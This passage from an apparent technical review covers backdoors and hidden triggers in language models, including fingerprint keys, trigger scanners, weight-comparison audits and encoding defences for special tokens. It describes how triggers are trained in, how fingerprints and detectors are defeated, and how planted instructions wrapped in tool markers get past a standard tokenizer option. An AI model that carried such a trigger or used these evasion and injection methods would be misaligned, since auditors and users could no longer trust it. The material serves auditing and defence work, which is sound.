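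Ownership fingerprints are the best-studied use of the technique. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a model's publisher chooses ten secret keys, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary entries, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The publisher then fine-tunes the model on the ten keys and 50 ordinary instructions so that it answers every key with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". If someone later releases a suspiciously similar model, the publisher can enter a key and check whether it gives the same answer.

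The researchers fingerprinted eleven models and then fine-tuned them on other data, as a user might. The table gives the share of keys that still worked in ten of them. The eleventh, which has a different architecture, kept more of its fingerprints.

| Method | Keys that still worked |
|---|---|
| Secret keys, training all parameters | 32–44% |
| Secret keys, training only the embeddings | 40–48% |
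| Secret keys, training the embeddings and a private adapter | 100% |
| The rare token "cf" as the trigger, training all parameters | 0% |

The perfect score depends on an unusual check, in which the publisher combines the suspect model's embedding table with the original model's other layers and a small private network, the adapter. Changes the user made to the other layers therefore don't affect the result. The result doesn't show that the suspect model would respond to the key by itself, and the publisher can't run the check if the user offers the model only through an online service.

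The failure of "cf" is more relevant to single tokens. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* suggests that such triggers are too short to form a reliable association, especially when later training can change their vectors. A reserved placeholder might last longer because ordinary fine-tuning data would not contain it, so its row in the input embedding matrix would receive no gradient. Fine-tuning could still change the other layers.

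Training all parameters also severely lowered scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and training only the embeddings lowered them further. The adapter version scored close to the original. Putting the key in a more natural dialogue and training the model only on the answer reduced the damage. Without the adapter, these changes also raised survival to 100% in 11 of 12 model-dataset combinations. With them, however, one Llama 2 model gave the secret answer to 35.7% of inputs that only resembled a key.

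In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) built their keys from under-trained tokens. They selected candidates with Land and Bartolo's output score, joined 11 to 15 of them into a key, and trained the model to answer the key with five more. Anyone who knows the key can check for the fingerprint through an ordinary interface, as long as the key reaches the model as the same tokens.

All four models learned their key. Cai and colleagues gave each model 500 random token sequences of similar length to see whether someone who didn't know the key could trigger the fingerprint by accident. They also tested keys made from tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The table shows the share of random sequences that produced the secret answer.

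| Model | Key of under-trained tokens | Key of random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.6% | 92.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.8% | Model did not learn the key |
| AmberChat | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | Model did not learn the key |

Under-trained tokens made the fingerprint much more specific, as the formula for ΔW x suggests. Accuracy on two benchmarks, one of word prediction and one of science questions, hardly changed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets. Cai and colleagues report this as 100% each time, but each model had only one key, so each figure reflects a single successful test. They acknowledge that publishing the method makes a key easier to search for.

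### How well fingerprints last

Later schemes mostly avoid strange tokens. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such schemes. Chain & Hash uses cryptography to choose the key-answer pairs, and ImF hides the ownership information in a reply that looks normal. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), each key has 16 tokens and each answer has only one, so a publisher can insert many pairs and count how many survive.

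A fingerprint that survives harmless fine-tuning may still not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. *ImF* (2025) reports that Chain & Hash's success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 100% to 50% after fine-tuning, and to 20% after fine-tuning combined with an attack designed to suppress fingerprints. Nasery, Contente and colleagues completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). *MEraser* (2025), a paper on erasing fingerprints, argues that every existing design trades secrecy against reliable verification.

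A fingerprint can thus be easy to defeat and still go unnoticed by an auditor who doesn't know that it exists.

### Recovering a trigger that nobody has described

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft for auditors who have only the model's files. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The scanner works in three main stages:

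1. It gives the model the chat-template tokens that come before a user's message and records what the model writes next, under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It places short pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

One of the reactions is an unusual attention pattern. Suppose the candidate trigger has X tokens, the whole input has N, and A_ij is the average attention weight from position i to position j. The scanner calculates

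L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) · Σ_{i=X+1}^{N} Σ_{j=1}^{X} A_ij

where β is a fixed weight. A low value means that the prompt's positions draw little information from the candidate, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of real triggers. The other two signs are a drop in the entropy of the output and a large difference from the output without the candidate.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them.

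The scanner could miss a trigger that is a reserved token, because it removes special tokens as boilerplate before it searches the leaked text for recurring strings. An auditor could avoid this by passing the reserved IDs directly to the third stage.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the method may also miss triggers inserted as fingerprints. One possible reason is that some fingerprinting methods train the model to output the answer but don't directly train it to output the key. When the fingerprinting team sampled 2,000 sentences from each of four such models, the secret answer appeared in only one sentence.

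Leakage is also less useful when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting rather than the full scanner, so the result casts more doubt on the premise that models leak their triggers than on the scanner itself.

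### Comparing the weights with the original model

An auditor who also has the original model can calculate ΔW directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token, without running the suspect model. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same model:

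z_v = (s_v − mean of s_v in clean models) / (standard deviation of s_v in clean models)

The method treats the token with the highest z as the suspect. That token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A detection version of the method flagged none of six clean models. The method discards punctuation and short fragments before naming a token, so anyone using it on placeholders should check that this filter doesn't remove them.

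An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer identified the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. The experiments also cover only small models. The score doesn't locate the mechanism either, since the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values.

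Khilar's models had frozen embeddings, like the one in the placeholder pilot. TrojFM, an attack Khilar cites, instead changes only the trigger tokens' embedding rows and succeeds 93.5% to 98.3% of the time. Comparing embedding tables would expose that attack but miss the frozen-embedding models, so an auditor needs to compare every layer.

A backdoor may not need training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which implants one by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits in the weights, but the Microsoft team says that reliable detection requires the unmodified original. Outsiders usually have no earlier version of a developer's own base model to compare it with.

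Khilar's review describes proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor. The proofs do not cover backdoors learned from poisoned examples, which may be easier to recover.

### Is a single token easier to find than a phrase?

A single-token trigger has one obvious weakness, which is that an auditor can try every ID. The number of possibilities rises steeply with the length of the trigger. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts are:

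| Trigger | Any token IDs | Numbered placeholders only |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 201,088 | 1,081 |
| Two tokens in order | 4.0 × 10^10 | 1.2 million |
| Five tokens in order | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^15 |

Testing each ID on its own is practical, and so is testing every pair of placeholders if each test is short. Longer phrases require a way to narrow the search. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches in one public contest recovered only about 16% of the triggers, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

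Triggers are often less exact than these counts imply. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor in Gemma-3-270m about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words outside the trigger could also activate a backdoor. Testing token IDs one at a time could therefore detect some trigger phrases as well.

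Including wrong passwords in the training data can make a model less likely to respond to them. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this, no wrong or altered form of the password "dziew" produced harmful answers more than 16.4% of the time.

Context is a bigger problem for a sweep. In the placeholder pilot, the correct token gave a poetic score of only 20.0 under an ordinary assistant prompt. A closely related model, whose password was "dziew", scored 14.4 under the same prompt with no password. An auditor trying every ID on ordinary prompts would probably dismiss such a small difference and miss a token that raises the score to 74.4 when the prompt also asks for a poetic style. The auditor would also miss a token that matters only during a particular tool call.

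The auditor must also recognise the behaviour. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, a program can detect that the outputs are nearly identical across prompts. But an auditor can notice a trigger that makes code slightly less secure only by asking for code and checking its security.

Finding the trigger is still hard even when the behaviour is known in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of several methods, found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

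### The record of confirmed cases

There appears to be no confirmed case of a released open-weight model with an undisclosed function tied to a reserved token. Several released models contain deliberate triggers, but these are publicly known. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, which learned language-switching triggers during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that a nine-token Latin phrase switches the 8-billion-parameter version's output from English to French.

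The trading firm Jane Street released three versions of DeepSeek-V3 with secret triggers as a puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, recounts one team's attempt to find them. Sending the models random prompts did not work. Contestants knew that the models had triggers, which an auditor rarely knows.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The closest thing to a practical case may be an ownership dispute. Cai and colleagues cite MiniCPM-V, a vision-language model, as a case where an embedded fingerprint helped prevent unauthorised use. They don't describe the fingerprint, so it may not have involved a special token.

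Nobody has shown that unexplained tokens such as Mistral's control_331 and the six placeholders among gpt-oss's working control tokens have a hidden effect, so they do not change this record. But the record could easily be incomplete, because a fingerprint works only while its key is secret, and a developer who had put one on a reserved token would have reason not to document it.

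## What developers and deployers can do about hidden tokens

A developer can prevent many token faults before releasing a model. A deployer, who runs the model in a product, cannot change how it was trained but controls which token IDs enter and leave it.

### Checks before release

Developers can run the round-trip test most easily just after building the tokenizer, before any model training. Land and Bartolo recommend doing so to confirm that the tokenizer handles hand-added tokens correctly. Repairing the tokenizer after training may let users type a token that never appeared in the training data. The test shows only that text can produce a token ID, so developers still have to check whether the training text produces it.

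Land and Bartolo also advise developers to process text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and running it. They single out special tokens written as plain text, and carriage returns, the invisible characters that some systems put at the end of each line. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break looks untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo suspect that the training data went through a clean-up step that isn't applied to users' messages. In Mistral's models, most of the under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return.

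Chat formatting also needs to be consistent between fine-tuning and later use. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) describes cases where the fine-tuning examples began with two beginning-of-text tokens and later prompts had only one, which made the model less accurate. Unsloth, the fine-tuning program Han works on, now removes the duplicate.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models for coding agents, warns that even a missing line break or an extra space can significantly degrade a model. During reinforcement learning, the Laguna developers checked after every reply that the production chat template produced exactly the same string as the training software. Developers should also compare the token IDs, because identical strings can have different IDs.

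A small training run can expose other mistakes before the full one starts. Land and Bartolo suggest looking for under-trained tokens after such a run, or testing on a different body of text. A useful but rare token may look untrained after a short run, so the developer should also count how often each ID occurs in the tokenized training data, which outsiders usually can't do.

A tokenizer's training data can show why a useless token is in the vocabulary, which a token count cannot. StarCoder2's tokenizer data is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several of the model's under-trained tokens to single files. One file repeated filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java, and another listed solutions to a word game. Land and Bartolo propose limiting how much one document can add to the count for a merge, but leave this for future research.

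These checks don't show outsiders what a reserved token is for. Developers could provide that information by publishing a table of reserved IDs, although this is not among Land and Bartolo's recommendations. For each ID, the table could give the printed name, the function, whether typed text can produce it, and the training stages in which it appeared. Parts of such a table already exist. Qwen has listed its early spare tokens, OpenAI's guide explains seven harmony tokens, and the Laguna report lists its new chat markers and when their training began. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could state in a few lines whether any of the 1,081 numbered placeholders appeared in training.

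Readers would have to trust much of the table, but they could check some entries against the model's weights. For example, if the table lists a placeholder token as never trained, but its row in the input embedding matrix looks quite different from those of the other spare tokens, the developer would need to explain the difference.

### Reusing ordinary tokens instead of keeping spares

Langlais and colleagues at the French company Pleias avoided the need for spare tokens by reusing the last 19 entries their tokenizer had learned. The word fragment "influenc" (ID 65,517) became the marker for the start of a user's query, and the French word "magnifique" for the end of the model's report on that query. The team had built the tokenizer from a representative sample of the model's training data, so the last entries were also among the least trained.

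This method leaves no unused IDs and doesn't enlarge the embedding table. Each marker also starts with a trained vector, which avoids the problems of a near-zero row. The words that lost their entries now take several tokens each, but this affects only 19 of about 65,000 entries.

Developers who recycle ordinary tokens as control tokens need to change the tokenizer carefully. If it kept the old rule for building "magnifique", any French text containing the word would insert a control token. The original and recycled tokenizers also give different meanings to the same ID, so swapping one for the other is unsafe. An auditor who looked only at the embeddings would see 19 trained tokens and have no reason to suspect a special function. Langlais and colleagues published the list of replacements, which solves this problem for their models.

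The model also has to unlearn the tokens' old meanings. Langlais and colleagues think learning the new meanings probably accounts for much of the large drop in loss at the start of training. However, they trained the models on about 9.5 billion tokens of examples in the new format, and a few hundred examples may not have the same effect.

### Preparing a spare token for use

A developer who keeps spare tokens has to give a token a sensible starting vector and then train it. The Laguna developers gave their chat, reasoning and tool-call markers random vectors before pretraining, and those vectors stayed unchanged until the first stage of chat training. The smaller model, XS.2, tolerated this. In the larger M.1, the mismatch between these vectors and ordinary embeddings caused sudden jumps in the gradient and left some of the model's expert subnetworks inactive. Size may not be the only reason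 for the difference, since XS.2 also had other stability fixes learned from M.1.

To solve the problem, the developers first gave each marker the average of its pieces' vectors, as Rana and colleagues did for new words. They then trained only the model's input and output tables for 100 steps. The Laguna report says this combination gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formed tool calls from the start.

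Vector swaps by Zhan and colleagues in Llama-3.1 showed that averaging alone does not make a working control token. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) similarly describes averages as a reasonable start for new vocabulary in general, but no substitute for fine-tuning.

*Token Distillation* (2025) uses a more elaborate method to set a new token's starting vector, adjusting it until the model behaves as it did when the tokenizer split the same text into pieces. This makes sense for a technical term, whose pieces already convey some meaning. It is less obviously useful for a turn marker, because the developer wants the marker to have an effect that the split text does not.

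Padding is one of the simplest uses for a spare token. Training software adds padding to short examples to match the length of longer ones, and excludes it from the loss. According to Han, if padding and the end-of-sequence token share an ID, a program that excludes every padding ID also excludes the real endings, so the model isn't trained to stop and may generate text forever. Unsloth fixes this by using an untrained token for padding.

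A separate padding token can still cause trouble in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. About 5% of M.1's training tokens were padding. Their vectors were all identical, so the model sent them to the same experts and could overload those experts. For XS.2, the developers added an option to keep padding away from the experts.

### What went wrong with Llama 3's base model

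The best-known fault with reserved tokens arose when people fine-tuned Llama 3. Meta released a base model and an instruction-tuned version with the same vocabulary, but only the tuned version had learned the chat markers. Han warns that using the chat template with the base model can produce NaN ("not a number") gradients, which can ruin a training run. His list of untrained tokens includes placeholders 0 to 250, the end-of-turn marker, and the markers that start and end a header.

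Anyone with the weights can check whether those rows are empty. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a repaired copy of the base model on Hugging Face, reports that the rows for the three chat markers are zero in the original. The 70B base model seems to have a milder form of the fault, with tiny values instead of zeros.

The evidence that these rows caused the failed training runs is weaker. The page for the repaired copy says only that they "might cause NaN gradients". Astronomer's *Llama 3 8B GPTQ 8 Bit*, the page for a compressed version of the model, attributes the failures directly to the untrained tokens. Both statements come from people who repaired the model, not from Meta.

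Another user's test points to a different cause, a missing beginning-of-text token. In the Hugging Face discussion *Update post-processor to add bos*, the user reports that fine-tuning the base model gave an infinite gradient norm and a high loss until a tokenizer change added the token.

Both explanations could be right. Suppose a training example starts with a chat marker whose row is zero. Attention at the first position has only that vector to read, so in Llama 3's design the vector stays at zero through every layer. RMSNorm, the rescaling step in each layer, magnifies small changes around zero by

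1/√ε ≈ 316

for Llama 3's setting of ε = 10^−5. The gradient passes back through this step in all 32 layers of the 8B model. If it grew by a factor of only 4 per layer, it would reach

4^32 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

which is about the size at which Liu and colleagues found that common training software computes an infinite norm. With a beginning-of-text token in front, the marker's vector would stop being zero after the first attention layer. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and a missing start token could also raise the loss by itself.

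The usual repair sets every untrained row to the average of the trained rows. Han advises excluding the untrained rows from the average because zeros would shrink it. With roughly 250 zero rows out of 128,256, including them would shrink the average by only about 0.2%, so excluding them matters more in models with thousands of untrained rows.

A bigger weakness is that all the repaired tokens start with the same vector. The model can't distinguish the end of a turn from the start of a header by their input vectors until training separates them. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and usually freezes the embeddings, which would leave the vectors identical. Han therefore recommends training both embedding tables for anyone who must use these tokens with the base model. For longer training on new text, he suggests training the tables at a learning rate 5 to 10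 times lower than that of the other trained parts.

Another repaired copy, *Meta Llama 3 8B InitializedEmbeds*, takes the special-token vectors from the instruction-tuned model. This gives each marker its own vector, and the copy's maker expects the model to produce less nonsense when its input contains a header marker. But the base model's other layers still haven't been trained to interpret the markers. The simplest solution, and Han's first recommendation, is to use the chat template only with the instruction-tuned model.

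Any of these repairs can lead a later auditor to mistake an untrained placeholder for a trained token, so whoever repairs a model should record which rows they changed.

### Blocking tokens in the output

A deployer can stop a model from producing unwanted special tokens by excluding their IDs before the software picks the next token. If B is the set of blocked IDs, every token in B gets a probability of zero and the others share the whole probability:

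p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_{w∉B} exp(u_w · h)

This goes further than removing special tokens from the visible reply, because a token that the software hides remains in the sequence and can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

The obvious tokens to block are numbered placeholders and nameless rows. Blocking them would have prevented Mistral Large from producing control_331. It would also protect programs that fail when the model produces an ID missing from their tokenizer files, which frreiss feared would happen with gpt-oss-20b. The deployer must still allow the tokens that end a turn, call a tool or close a reasoning passage, so blocking can't prevent a glitch token from making the model end its reply too early.

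No published test appears to have measured how much this blocking improves safety. It does not stop special tokens in the input, and a model with a planted trigger can still misbehave using ordinary words. Deployers should also log each time a blocked token would have been the most probable choice, since this may indicate a problem earlier in the conversation.

Developers can also penalise malformed output during training. The Laguna developers gave a reward of −0.1 to any attempt that contained a malformed tool call or broke the chat template, compared with 1 for a solved task. This makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

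Some apparent token faults come from the software that reads the output. The Laguna developers found that existing programs for extracting tool calls were written to receive tokens one at a time. When several arrived together, the programs silently dropped any text after a boundary marker, which looked exactly as if the model had misused its special tokens.

### Encoding untrusted text as ordinary subwords

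A deployer can also keep reserved IDs out of untrusted input, such as web pages and tool results. Mistral AI's tokenizers do this by design. For other models, the standard remedy is to use the Hugging Face tokenizer option that splits the written forms of special tokens into subwords.

The option works only on added tokens that the tokenizer files declare as special. Many developers declare their tool markers as ordinary added tokens, so each marker keeps its single ID, and the software gives no warning. In Qwen3-8B, these markers include the tags around tool calls and tool results.

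Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is in the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token with the option off and on. They counted a tool or reasoning marker as missed if its ID stayed the same and writing the marker inside a message could put that ID into the prompt.

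The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 of the models, the option missed at least one such marker. The number missed ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. The families that Zhan and colleagues examined most closely differ widely:

| Model family | Tool and reasoning markers missed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 |
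| Qwen3 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

Many of the 255 models share a configuration, so they do not reflect 255 separate decisions. The count also includes markers for reasoning passages, which don't carry tool results. It leaves out markers that the chat template already puts in the prompt, although an extra copy of one could still create a false boundary.

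In four models with markers that the standard option misses, planted instructions framed only with those markers succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the markers were encoded as single token IDs than when they were split into subwords. Instructions framed as a system message were more effective, and the standard option still stops those.

Zhan and colleagues' corrected encoder handles trusted and untrusted text separately:

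1. The software encodes the developer's own text and the template's markers as usual.
2. It encodes untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that no longer looks for added tokens but is otherwise unchanged.
3. It joins the resulting lists of IDs and sends them straight to the model.

The last step matters because joining the pieces as text and encoding them again would restore the reserved IDs. Sending untrusted text directly to the byte-pair encoding step is simpler, but it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and deletes emoji. A quick test on plain control strings would miss these errors because the shortcut handles those strings correctly.

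A few models need another change because byte-pair encoding itself could produce their reserved IDs. In Kimi-K2, for example, the IDs of five tool markers lie within the ordinary vocabulary. For such models, the encoder splits the text into the fewest tokens possible without using a reserved ID. A valid split always exists because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes.

The encoder works regardless of what an added token does, so it also keeps unexplained placeholders out of untrusted text. For models like Kimi-K2, however, the deployer needs a list of the reserved IDs, which is another reason for developers to publish one. The method also requires software that tracks which text is untrusted. A customer of a hosted service that accepts only strings can't apply it.

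The encoder seems to affect ordinary use very little. It changed no token in 562 harmless tool results with the tokenizers of three models. On 57 ordinary agent tasks, run three times each, success was 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant and is probably chance, since the encoder leaves text without control strings unchanged. Documentation that quotes chat markers gets different token IDs, but the deployer wants the model to treat those markers as text.

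The protection is partial, because vectors other than a marker's own can carry a similar signal. The encoder also does not remove under-trained subwords or triggers made of ordinary words, and it does not check the system prompt or anything else the deployer has marked as trusted.
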